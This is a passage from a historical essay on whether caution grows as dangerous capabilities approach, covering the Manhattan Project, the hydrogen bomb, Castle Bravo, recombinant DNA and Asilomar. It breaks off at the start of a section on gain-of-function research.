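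Fermi took great care inside the building. Cadmium absorbs neutrons, so the team ran cadmium rods through the pile to hold the reaction down. One would drop in automatically if the neutron count rose too high. A physicist stood ready with an axe to cut the rope holding another, and three men waited above the pile with a cadmium solution to pour over it. On 2 December 1942 Fermi had the last rod pulled out a little at a time and compared each neutron count with his prediction. When the automatic rod dropped because its limit had been set too low, he sent everyone to lunch. That afternoon the pile sustained a chain reaction for about four and a half minutes, at half a watt, before he shut it down.

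Fermi had good reason to expect that he could control the pile. Fewer than one in a hundred of the neutrons from fission emerge late, some of them many seconds after the nucleus splits. Just past the critical point, the chain reaction needs these late neutrons to keep growing, so the pile's power rises slowly enough for an operator to push a rod back in. But the pile had no radiation shield or cooling system, and this was the first test of the theory. Building it in the forest would have protected the city even if Fermi had been wrong, and Compton gave up that protection to save time.

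As reactors grew more powerful, precautions became more expensive. In early 1943 the team took the pile apart and rebuilt it outside the city with a shield. The army and its contractor, the chemical company DuPont, built the full-size plutonium reactors at Hanford, in a thinly populated part of Washington State. Workers there separated the plutonium by remote control, using early closed-circuit television, in a plant Ord calls the first of its kind. Caution increased with the hazard here, although much of it came from the army and DuPont, which had long experience of explosives. Caution was also compatible with the schedule, because the plant could not run without protecting its operators from lethal hazards.

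### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists in Berkeley to work out how to build a bomb. Teller asked what the explosion would do to the surrounding air. Nitrogen makes up most of the atmosphere, and if the explosion made nitrogen nuclei fuse, the energy might heat the air enough to fuse more of them. The fire would then spread around the world. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Oppenheimer took a train to discuss the danger with Compton in Michigan. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

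If he meant it, a big enough shared danger could have stopped one side of the race. This was never tested, because Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, calculated that the reaction was extremely unlikely and soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin gave the argument in detail in a classified 1946 report, LA-602. A fire can spread through the air only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Hot electrons give off energy as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The three assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse far more readily than was likely, and still found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank at very high temperatures, which only bombs much larger than any then planned could produce. They also called for further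 work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

The report came a year after the Trinity test, the first atomic explosion, so it can't have reassured the people who carried out the test. Wiescher and Langanke point out that in July 1945 nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory first measured this in the 1950s, with an accelerator built for the purpose, and found that the rate was lower than Teller's group had assumed. For security reasons, the experimenters were not told directly what the measurements were for.

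According to a popular story, Compton set a numerical limit on the risk he would accept of igniting the air and sea. The story comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. In Nautilus's account, the project was to go ahead only if the chance was below three in a million. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives the figure as slightly less than one in three million, about nine times smaller.

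Such a limit would have been an early if-then commitment with a probability attached. But Bethe said Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and there was no chance at all of ignition. The calculations support him, since they compare energy gained with energy lost and don't produce a probability. A figure such as three in a million could only be the chance that the physicists had made a mistake, and there is no sign that anyone estimated that.

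Bethe came to speak more dismissively of the fear that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) called the public's concern "very well taken" and said that it needed detailed examination. In 1991 he told Horgan that the idea was "absolute nonsense". He also recalled that Fermi had offered bets on it at Trinity to relieve the tension.

The physicists behaved as careful people should, taking the danger seriously three years before the test and relaxing because of a calculation that later measurements confirmed. Ord criticises the process because nobody outside the project could check the work and the people doing it wanted their country to have the bomb. He suggests that a separate team could have analysed the problem independently, while another looked for the best arguments against going ahead. Either would have taken little effort.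 The check that the physicists did make took a little of the theorists' time and delayed nothing, so we can learn little from it about what they would have given up if the answer had been less clear.

### The deaths of Daghlian and Slotin

The project was much less careful about a smaller danger, accidental chain reactions in the laboratory. To find out how much plutonium would sustain a chain reaction, physicists at Los Alamos surrounded a core by hand with material that reflected neutrons back into it, and stopped just before the critical point. Richard Feynman compared this to tickling the tail of a sleeping dragon. In one experiment, Otto Frisch leaned over an unshielded uranium assembly, and his body reflected enough neutrons to start a reaction. He knocked some of the uranium away in time.

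On 21 August 1945, a few days after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was working alone at night, against the rules, when he dropped a heavy brick onto a plutonium core. He died 25 days later. The laboratory then required at least two people, more instruments and a written plan for such experiments. It also discussed remote-controlled equipment, but assembly by hand continued.

On 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was holding two halves of a beryllium shell apart with a screwdriver when the screwdriver slipped and the shell closed around the same core that had killed Daghlian. Slotin pulled the top half off, which probably saved the seven other people in the room. He died nine days later. He had done the demonstration many times and had removed the spacers meant to keep the halves apart. After his death, Los Alamos ended hand assembly and moved operators about a quarter of a mile from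 the experiments.

These workers understood the hazard as well as anyone, and Hanford had shown that remote handling was possible, yet they changed their methods only after two deaths. The race with Germany or Japan is hard to blame, because both accidents happened after the fighting had stopped. Normalisation of deviance explains them better, since every safe demonstration made the screwdriver look more acceptable. The lesson is limited because criticality experiments endangered only the people in the room, so physicists could learn from mistakes and try again, which would have been impossible after an accident that ignited the atmosphere.

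### After the German threat faded

Most of the scientists who worked on the bomb said they were trying to get it before Hitler did. Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, whose memorandum launched the British programme, argued in 1940 that the most effective answer to a German bomb would be to threaten Germany with a similar one. If this was the scientists' real reason, evidence that Germany had no bomb should have made them reconsider.

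Germany decided against a large bomb programme in 1942, and by the end of 1944, before the Allies had built their own bomb, Allied investigators knew that Germany was nowhere near a weapon. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), treat the "nonexistent Nazi bomb" as a warning about mistaken races. Ord thinks that the scientists' fear was reasonable given what they knew, and that Germany had the industrial capacity, since it spent more on V-2 rockets than the United States did on the atomic bomb. But he is puzzled that the Allies, who spent almost $2 billion on the bomb, did so little spying on the German programme until after D-Day.

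Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, asked to leave when he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he left at the end of 1944. He is usually described as the only scientist to quit the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. Security officials pressed him not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his example could not influence them.

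Oppenheimer testified at his 1954 security hearing that work at Los Alamos sped up after Germany surrendered (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002). He didn't think the laboratory ever worked harder to save time than between the surrender and the atomic bombing of Japan. He had suggested design changes that would use the scarce nuclear material more efficiently, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, rejected them because he considered any delay unacceptable. Bethe testified at the same hearing that he had paid little attention to the moral questions until the work was finished, or perhaps slightly earlier.

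The scientists at Chicago thought about those questions sooner, because they had finished most of their work on reactors by 1945 and many of them had time. In June, seven of them, chaired by the physicist James Franck, sent the government a report predicting that a surprise attack on Japan would start a nuclear arms race. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. A panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, considered possible demonstrations and concluded that none was likely to end the war. Oppenheimer later admitted that the panel "didn't know beans" about the military situation in Japan.

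On 12 July the Chicago laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, polled 150 of its scientists on how to use the bomb.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in the way that is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
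| Demonstrate it publicly but don't use it in the war | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and don't use it in the war | 3 | 2% |

Over four fifths of those polled chose some kind of demonstration, but the most popular option is ambiguous, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean dropping a bomb on a military base. The poll had no visible effect. Szilard also wrote a petition, dated 17 July, asking President Truman not to use the bomb until Japan had heard the surrender terms and had a chance to accept them. He and 69 others signed it, but it never reached Truman. Ord writes that its main result was to encourage Groves to act against Szilard and fire many of the signers.

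The scientists did voice more caution as the bomb came near. The poll took place four days before the Trinity test, and Szilard dated his petition the day after it. Oppenheimer also remembered the wider anxiety at Los Alamos beginning towards the end of the war. But they were trying to influence how the government would use the bomb, and none of these proposals would have delayed building it. The people closest to finishing it also seem to have objected least. Oppenheimer called Chicago the "hotbed" of the debate and heard very little of it at Los Alamos, where he had discouraged Teller from circulating the petition.

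By then the scientists had little power to stop anything. In 1941 Roosevelt had reserved decisions about nuclear policy for a small political committee, and the project's scientists were told not to discuss or suggest policy. They could still have slowed down or left, as Rotblat did, but a physicist who resigned in the spring of 1945 would have done so while the war with Japan was killing thousands of people every week.

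### The hydrogen bomb from 1949 to 1952

Soon after Trinity, Oppenheimer asked Groves for his view of work on the hydrogen bomb, which physicists called the "Super". Groves was unsure whether his orders covered it. Four years later, Oppenheimer led nuclear scientists' most determined attempt to stop a weapon from being developed.

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the American Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked its scientific advisers whether to respond with an all-out effort to build the Super, a hydrogen bomb. On 30 October the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, advised against it. None of the eight members present supported the effort. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the bomb might become a weapon of "genocide" and should never be produced. The other two, Fermi and the physicist I. I. Rabi, called it "necessarily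 an evil thing", but proposed that nations pledge not to develop it and wanted American restraint to depend on the Soviet response. They thought that other countries could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

The committee gave a determined effort a better than even chance of success within five years, and the first test came three years later. So a group of experts saw that a dangerous capability was near, estimated its timing fairly well and recommended stopping, as one would expect if caution grows as such capabilities approach.

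In the same report, the members asked for more material for atomic bombs, more work on battlefield nuclear weapons and, if tests went well, fission bombs boosted by a small amount of fusion. They thought the United States could respond to a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its existing arsenal, and so would lose little by holding back.

The AEC's commissioners could advise on whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, but they told the president in a memorandum, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that the final decision was not theirs. Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one, and they said yes. On 31 January 1950 he announced that work on the bomb would continue.

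At first the decision produced little progress. Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (August 1950) still left open whether any hydrogen bomb was feasible. New calculations had shown that the favoured design would probably fail. Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different approach, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses the fusion fuel before it ignites. In June AEC chairman Gordon Dean brought the leading weapons physicists together in Princeton, and Oppenheimer presided.

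Dean testified at the 1954 hearing that after two days of the meeting everyone at the table was enthusiastic, and Oppenheimer was "almost thrilled". Four days later Dean committed the AEC to a new plant that it had no budget for. To explain the change, Oppenheimer called the 1949 design a tortured thing, and said this had made it possible to argue that the country should not want the weapon even if it could have it. The 1951 programme, he said, was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". In his account, when people see something technically sweet, they build it and argue about its use only after it works.

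If Oppenheimer was right, solving the technical problem weakened the moral objection, even though the weapon could kill as many civilians as before. Progress towards a dangerous capability would then directly reduce caution. Other events could also explain why the opposition faded, so the dates need to be compared.

The committee already knew about the Soviet atomic test when it advised against the Super, so the test can't explain a change between 1949 and 1951. The test did influence Truman, and it probably made restraint harder for everyone to defend.

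The Korean War, which began in June 1950, is a more plausible explanation for Bethe's change of course. He had refused to work on the hydrogen bomb and had criticised it publicly, and Polenberg notes that he put aside his reservations only after the war began. The war may have brought him back to Los Alamos, but Bethe said in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that his main motive for starting that summer was the hope of proving the weapon impossible, which he thought would make the United States safest. When the new design showed that it was very likely possible, he wanted his country to have it "first and as soon as possible".

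Truman's order can explain more simply why Oppenheimer stopped arguing in 1950, but not why he was excited in 1951 or why the physicists were still quarrelling until the Princeton meeting. Once the president had decided, the advisers had no policy question left to answer, and Bethe recalled that Truman had told the committee not to discuss its reasons.

The committee's opposition had also been partly technical from the start. Its members wrote that their reasons came largely from the nature of the weapon and the work needed to build it, and Dean said the 1949 design would have meant giving up too many atomic bombs. Someone who opposed a wasteful failure could reasonably support a design that worked. This defence covers the practical objection but not the one about genocide, which applied even more strongly to a bomb that worked. Under cross-examination, in an exchange printed in Time's *The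 Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer conceded that the majority had opposed the programme itself, not just a rushed version of it.

The testimony also needs some discounting. Oppenheimer was defending himself against the charge that he had delayed the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to stress how eagerly he accepted the new design. Dean and Bethe were both trying to help him. But Bethe's account of his own motives did not obviously help Oppenheimer, and Dean's spending commitment, an action rather than a recollection, came at a time that fits the story.

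The order probably made further opposition largely futile, the war made it less comfortable, and the design removed any remaining reluctance. Bethe's reasoning also shows how technical success could reduce caution even if the elegance of the idea swayed no one. He reasoned that if Americans could build the bomb, so could Russians, so the discovery that brought the weapon closer also made the race look real. This fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' prediction that competitors start to cut corners when the route to success becomes clear.

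The physicist Herbert York, who directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore in the 1950s, later defended the committee's advice in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. He argued that the United States could have waited without serious danger, because its large stock of atomic bombs would have protected it even if the Soviet Union had built a hydrogen bomb first. We can't know whether the Soviet Union would have held back in return, and its own serious effort had begun at about the same time as the American one.

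Oppenheimer opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, and the AEC withdrew his security clearance in 1954, partly because of his conduct over the weapon. Anyone who considered opposing a later weapon could see that dissent had helped cost one of the country's most famous physicists his clearance.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, six weeks before Oppenheimer's hearing opened, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected about 5 megatons, equivalent to 5 million tons of TNT, but it produced 15 megatons. The Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* quotes a member of Congress's atomic energy committee as saying the blast was so far beyond expectations that "you might say it was out of control".

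The error came from the fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to contribute to the explosion and treated lithium-7 as inert. When hit by very fast neutrons, lithium-7 also produced tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and contributed more energy than the lithium-6. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September.

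Ord uses this mistake to question the earlier calculation about the atmosphere. The designers of Bravo had more time, more data and a better understanding of fusion than the Berkeley group had in 1942, but were still wrong by a factor of three. He argues that a calculation on which human survival depends should have less than a 1% chance of a major error, and that Bravo makes such confidence hard to justify.

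The comparison is a little unfair to the Berkeley physicists and their successors. The analysis of the atmosphere used deliberately pessimistic assumptions, which left room for ordinary errors, whereas the Bravo designers made a best estimate. But pessimistic assumptions don't protect against a reaction that nobody thought to include, which was the mistake at Bikini. Wiescher and Langanke point out that the 1946 analysis also left out a reaction, the one between a bomb's neutrons and nitrogen that makes radioactive carbon. That reaction could not set the air on fire, but nuclear tests later doubled the share of radioactive carbon in the atmosphere.

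Bravo led the testers to enlarge the danger zone around Bikini, but twenty-six days later they fired the next bomb in the series, Castle Romeo. It produced 11 megatons, although the original prediction was 4. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused nuclear testing only in late 1958, after years of public protest over fallout, and the Soviet Union ended the pause in September 1961.

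## Did caution over recombinant DNA last once the technique worked?

In 1974 molecular biologists stopped part of their own research across a whole field, which nuclear physicists had never done. They had just learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism with enzymes and joining it to DNA from another. They could copy, or "clone", a gene by inserting it into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria reproduce along with their own, and letting the bacteria multiply.

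Researchers usually worked with *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Some biologists feared that *E. coli* carrying genes from a tumour virus could infect a laboratory worker and then spread cancer through the population. They also worried about creating bacteria that made new toxins or resisted antibiotics, though nobody had seen any of these harms occur.

### Giving up the tumour-virus experiment

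In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, said at a summer course that she planned to put genes from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*. Biologists suspected that SV40 might cause cancer in people. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, called her supervisor, Paul Berg, to object. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025), Berg dismissed Pollack's worries at first, but dropped the experiment a few months later after talking to friends and colleagues.

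Mertz had already told Berg she would not continue with it. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), she didn't want to be the person who "created a monster that killed a million people". She was also uneasy about where genetic engineering might lead, and thought society should decide whether to use such discoveries.

In 1972 Janet Mertz and Ronald Davis found that the enzyme *Eco*RI left "sticky" ends on the DNA it cut, which made pieces from different organisms easy to join. Mertz used it to build SV40 plasmids that could, in theory, multiply in *E. coli*. When someone at a meeting that August asked whether she had tried growing them in the bacteria, she answered that she had sterilised them instead. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, points out that the experiment could have made her the first person to demonstrate gene cloning.

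Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) did so in March 1973, using Mertz and Davis's method to clone genes for antibiotic resistance. Later that year they cloned frog DNA with John Morrow, another of Berg's students, who told Berg only when the work was finished. Berg's laboratory lost its lead, and Cohen and Boyer became the legal inventors of the technique. But the laboratory's restraint had some effect on later work. Morrow had watched Mertz give up her experiment, and he chose frog DNA partly because it was less likely to raise safety concerns.

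Boyer announced the first result in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids. The participants were excited and worried, and voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The academy put Berg in charge. By then scientists were asking him and Cohen for materials. Berg told Time's *DOOMSDAY* he was "really shocked" that some of them planned the tumour-virus experiment he had given up two years earlier.

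### The moratorium and the Asilomar conference

On 26 July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, published a letter in *Science*. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), they asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two types of experiment:

- making plasmids that could give bacteria a toxin or an antibiotic resistance that they did not already have;
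- joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself.

The signatories also asked colleagues to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to plasmids, but did not ask them to stop. They acknowledged that they were responding to "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon worthwhile experiments.

The moratorium lasted seven months, and Grace (2015) found in *The Asilomar Conference* that scientists universally heeded it. David Baltimore, who had signed the letter, set aside his work on polio. No law required compliance and nobody inspected laboratories, so "universally" means that no violation came to light.

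The timing supports the claim that caution grows as danger approaches. The moratorium began more than a year after Cohen and Boyer cloned their first genes. By then their method had, in Berg's words, "made it possible for anybody to do anything", but as far as anyone knew, no one had yet put a tumour virus into bacteria. Baltimore told Grace that the scientists spent little time on dangers more than five years away because the experiments they could already do kept them busy. Stopping was also relatively easy, as Collingridge would have expected, because the field was small and had no products to sell.

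In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the moratorium. Alex Capron, a law professor who attended, said in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that the organisers had called the meeting because of the dangers, but that participants were mostly excited about the work. During breaks they queued at a payphone to tell colleagues what they had heard.

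On the last evening, lawyers warned that scientists could be personally liable for an accident. The organisers stayed up writing a proposal, and nearly everyone accepted it the next morning. Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against it.

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* allowed most experiments to resume with safeguards matched to the estimated risk. Scientists would still put off cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. They would also develop weakened bacteria and plasmids that could hardly multiply outside a laboratory. The participants expected to relax these precautions if research showed the hazards were smaller than they feared.

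The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American work on recombinant DNA, issued guidelines in June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. For each permitted type of experiment, the NIH set a level of physical containment (P1 to P4) and a level of biological containment (EK1 to EK3). The table is based on the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

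| Level | What the NIH required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating aerosols |
| P3 | Negative air pressure throughout the laboratory |
| P4 | Measures for the most dangerous pathogens, such as airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel |
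| EK2 | A weakened K-12 strain, of which about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain that researchers had also tested by feeding it to animals |

The NIH also continued to forbid some experiments, including any deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment. Its guidelines were mandatory only for research that it supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Companies had no legal duty to follow them but generally did.

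### The race to clone insulin

Diabetics then used insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle, so a bacterium that made human insulin would be very valuable. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the moratorium that both men had endorsed. In 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech to exploit the technique. By then Boyer's laboratory was competing with Howard Goodman's at UCSF and Walter Gilbert's at Harvard to clone the insulin gene.

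Axel Ullrich, a researcher in Goodman's group, broke the NIH guidelines on 16 January 1977 when he began cloning the rat insulin gene with a plasmid called pBR322. He believed that the NIH had cleared the plasmid, which the agency had approved but not yet certified for use. The UCSF scientists discovered the breach on 4 February but continued working with the clones until 3 March, and showed that one contained part of the insulin gene.

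The researchers eventually destroyed the clones and published a version of the experiment that used a certified plasmid. They finished this version only three weeks after the NIH certified the plasmid, which led some people to suspect that they had not done the work as described. A writer who spent 95 days in Boyer's laboratory around this time reported that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

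A careful person could have made the initial mistake, but the scientists chose to continue for a month after discovering it. They were racing a rival, and nobody had yet shown that their plasmid was safe enough. The community had observed a voluntary moratorium in 1974, but three years later it was failing to follow a written rule. Ullrich's breach is only one case, but Yi found that several groups in the race looked for ways around the rules.

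Genentech found a legal way around the NIH rules. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, which Boyer did not want to work in, so the company paid chemists to build an artificial gene instead. The NIH had written its strictest rules for natural DNA because an unknown fragment of it might contain a hidden virus. Chemists who assembled a gene from scratch knew what was in it, so this method avoided the main hazard. Genentech's bacteria made human insulin in September 1978. Gilbert's group had to use a P4 laboratory in Britain, where it cloned only rat genes.

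The rules probably made insulin research safer because they gave Genentech a commercial reason to choose the less hazardous method. A rule requiring everyone to wait would not have given the company that reason.

### The evidence for relaxing the rules

The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978, especially for work with *E. coli*, and the new version took effect in January 1979. A year later the agency moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. By about 1982 local institutions handled what little oversight remained.

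Some of the evidence came from a meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, where infectious disease specialists reviewed what they knew about K-12. Laboratories had grown this strain for decades, and when volunteers swallowed it, it usually died out within days. The participants agreed that inserting foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into a bacterium that could cause an epidemic. They were less certain whether it might pass a plasmid to hardier bacteria in the gut. Many of them studied gut infections, so they had less to gain from faster gene cloning than the molecular biologists did.

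Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at the NIH, tested the original fear directly. They chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents and infects mice so easily that a tiny dose produces antibodies in the blood. In a P4 laboratory, their team put the virus's complete DNA into weakened *E. coli*, then gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection. If bacteria could deliver a tumour virus to an animal, the mice should have developed antibodies.

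None of the mice that received live bacteria became infected. Some mice did become infected when the team injected them with purified DNA, or with bacterial viruses, containing two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end, but this was far less likely than with polyoma itself. Critics pointed out that recombinant material could therefore occasionally carry an infection. But these infections required an injection, whereas the fear in 1971 had been that a laboratory worker would swallow the bacteria.

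The team published its main results in March 1979, two months after the relaxed rules took effect. Rowe and Martin worked at the NIH, so it did not have to wait for publication, but it clearly relaxed the rules before the scientific debate was finished. The precautions themselves had delayed the experiment. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, wrote in his memoir that the Asilomar rules had "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks".

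A 1977 discovery in basic biology was also reassuring. Stretches of DNA called introns interrupt many animal genes, and bacteria can't remove them, so a random fragment of animal DNA was unlikely to produce a working protein in *E. coli*.

In a draft update to his 1974 letter, written in February 1978, Berg said that scientists had completed more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA and seen no sign of harm, which had "strikingly altered our assessment". This record was the weakest part of the case for relaxing precautions. Even if each study had carried a one in 200 chance of causing harm, there would have been about a 29% chance of seeing no harm in 250 studies. Many of those scientists had also been working under the precautions that Berg now thought unnecessary. The polyoma experiment and the research on K-12 were better evidence, because they tested how harm might happen.

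### How much was learning and how much was interest?

As this evidence came in, biologists were also resisting outside control. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a three-month moratorium on recombinant DNA work after Harvard asked to build a containment laboratory. A board of residents heard more than 100 hours of testimony, and the city then wrote the NIH guidelines into local law. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research. Berg spent much of his time opposing such proposals, and none of the bills became law.

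The political threat gave scientists another reason to say that the danger was small, but it may also have kept the rules strict for longer. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, wrote in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that pressure from Congress and the health secretary may have slowed the revision of the guidelines. The 1976 guidelines also lacked a clear procedure for changing them, so every proposal to relax them could look like an attempt to break them. By early 1979 Maxine Singer, who had helped to raise the alarm in 1973 and to organise Asilomar, was complaining that the process was too slow.

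Some scientists relaxed too early to have been responding to the later findings, which suggests that interest explains why they did. Watson wanted to end the moratorium at Asilomar, with or without guidelines, and the UCSF group broke the rules several months before the Falmouth meeting.

Learning better explains why the rules changed. The participants at Asilomar had said they would relax their precautions if the hazards proved smaller than feared, and later evidence showed that the hazards were smaller. In late 1978 Fredrickson added members from outside science to the advisory committee, so people with little to gain from the research took part in later decisions. In 1980 and 1981 some of the Asilomar organisers proposed turning the remaining requirements into a voluntary code. Fredrickson relaxed the rules further but kept the committee. Institutions that receive NIH money must still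 follow the guidelines.

Commercial interest probably led the NIH to relax its rules faster and further than the evidence alone justified. Yi argues that campaigns for deregulation and private ownership gained political force from the mid-1970s and contributed to the relaxation. The polyoma team had tested one virus in a few laboratory systems, yet by 1980 the NIH had relaxed its rules for nearly all experiments. The feared harms have not appeared in the decades since, so the agency seems to have been right, but it could not have been certain of that in 1980.

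Watson thought the episode had been a mistake. He called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", said he had been a "jackass" to sign the letter, and compared the alarm to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s. He was right that the danger was small. But at Asilomar he had complained that scientists could not measure the risks, and if so, he could not have known in 1975 that they were small.

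In a television interview in March 1977, Berg said that speaking out had been the right thing to do "in that time and place", but would not say whether he would do it again. He had better reasons for his caution than Watson acknowledged. After a first, smaller meeting at Asilomar in January 1973, he tested his laboratory's staff for antibodies to the virus SV40 and found that all of them had been exposed to it. Many people entering the field were biochemists with no training in handling infectious material, and some still pipetted it by mouth. If recombinant bacteria had been dangerous, such laboratories would not have contained them.

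Walters estimated that Asilomar and the NIH committee together set research back by "2 or 3 years at the most". He admired the process and was judging it in retrospect, but the speed of the insulin race also suggests that the delay was modest. Individual scientists such as Mertz lost more, and Fredrickson estimated that the controversy took at least half of his working time from 1976 to 1978.

The benefit of those years of caution is hard to judge, because there turned out to be almost no danger. Grace, who studied Asilomar as a possible precedent for work on AI risk, concluded that its most reliable benefit was better safety practice in laboratories generally. She found that experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known in 1975 that the risks were small. She also learned that the weakened bacteria, one of the main safeguards, were hardier than their designers believed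 and so would have worked less well than expected.

Grace asked what would have happened if the fears had been justified. Suppose dangerous organisms escaped from laboratories once a month and the new precautions halved the number of escapes. The precautions would prevent half the harm if each escape caused a brief stomach illness, but if a single escape could destroy civilisation, they would delay the catastrophe by about a month. The scientists' willingness to pause for seven months doesn't show that they would have closed the field for good. Grace doubted that moderate evidence of danger would have overcome their wish to continue and their belief in free inquiry.

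### Who and what Asilomar left out

Scientists who looked back at Asilomar on its fiftieth anniversary in 2025 mostly praised it. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) called the guidelines a remarkable success but thought the fears had been greatly overstated. Imperiale told Michigan Public that gathering the experts had made sense in 1975 because so few people did the work. He has since come to think that researchers should not decide such questions alone, and he doubts that a similar meeting could work now that the tools are cheap and widespread.

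Historians were more interested in what the moratorium and the conference left out. Yi concluded that the moratorium did nothing about the commercial motives already emerging. Few people at the conference knew about Stanford's patent application, and Cohen refused to discuss it when one of his collaborators asked him about it there. Cobb looked at who was missing from the debate. Francis Crick, Watson's partner in discovering the structure of DNA, avoided the subject in public for decades. Niels Jerne, a Danish immunologist, agreed to help organise the conference but never took part. Nobody came from Science for the People, a group of radical scientists whose members opposed genetic engineering. The group sent a document, which one organiser said most people "just read and threw away".

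Cobb thinks Crick would have added little, and that Jerne, who disliked restrictions on science, might have prevented an agreement. Matthew Meselson's absence mattered more, because he could have advised the conference on biological weapons, a danger its organisers had decided not to discuss. Meselson was a molecular biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to end the American biological weapons programme in 1969.

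Baltimore opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of biological warfare and the genetic engineering of people, even though he called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare". One of the conference's working groups had wanted to call for a treaty against military use, but the organisers left this out of their proposal because participants disagreed about whether it would restrict free inquiry. After objections in the final session, Berg offered a vaguer sentence, that some experiments should not be done with any containment then available.

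Decades later, Baltimore told Grace that natural organisms still made more promising weapons than artificial ones. But the weapons risk he had set aside was less hypothetical than the risks the scientists spent their time on at Asilomar. Before they met, the Soviet Union had started a secret programme to develop biological weapons with recombinant DNA.

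## Who stopped gain-of-function research on viruses, and for how long?

Molecular biologists paused in 1974, before anyone was known to have done the experiment they feared most. Virologists began arguing publicly about making flu viruses more contagious only after two laboratories had done it.

Gain-of-function research changes an organism's genes to give it a new or stronger trait. Most of it is uncontroversial, such as the work that produced bacteria that make human insulin, and the dispute is about a small part of the field. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, applies the term "gain-of-function research of concern" to work that changes a microbe's traits in ways that could make it more likely to sicken or kill people. In 2016 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, used the same term more narrowly,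 for work that could produce a pathogen both contagious and virulent enough to cause a pandemic.

Nearly all the attempts to restrain this research have been American, partly because the NIH has paid for so much of it.

| Restraint | Who applied it | What set it off | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on bird flu transmission experiments | Flu researchers | Alarm over two finished experiments | January 2012 to January 2013 |
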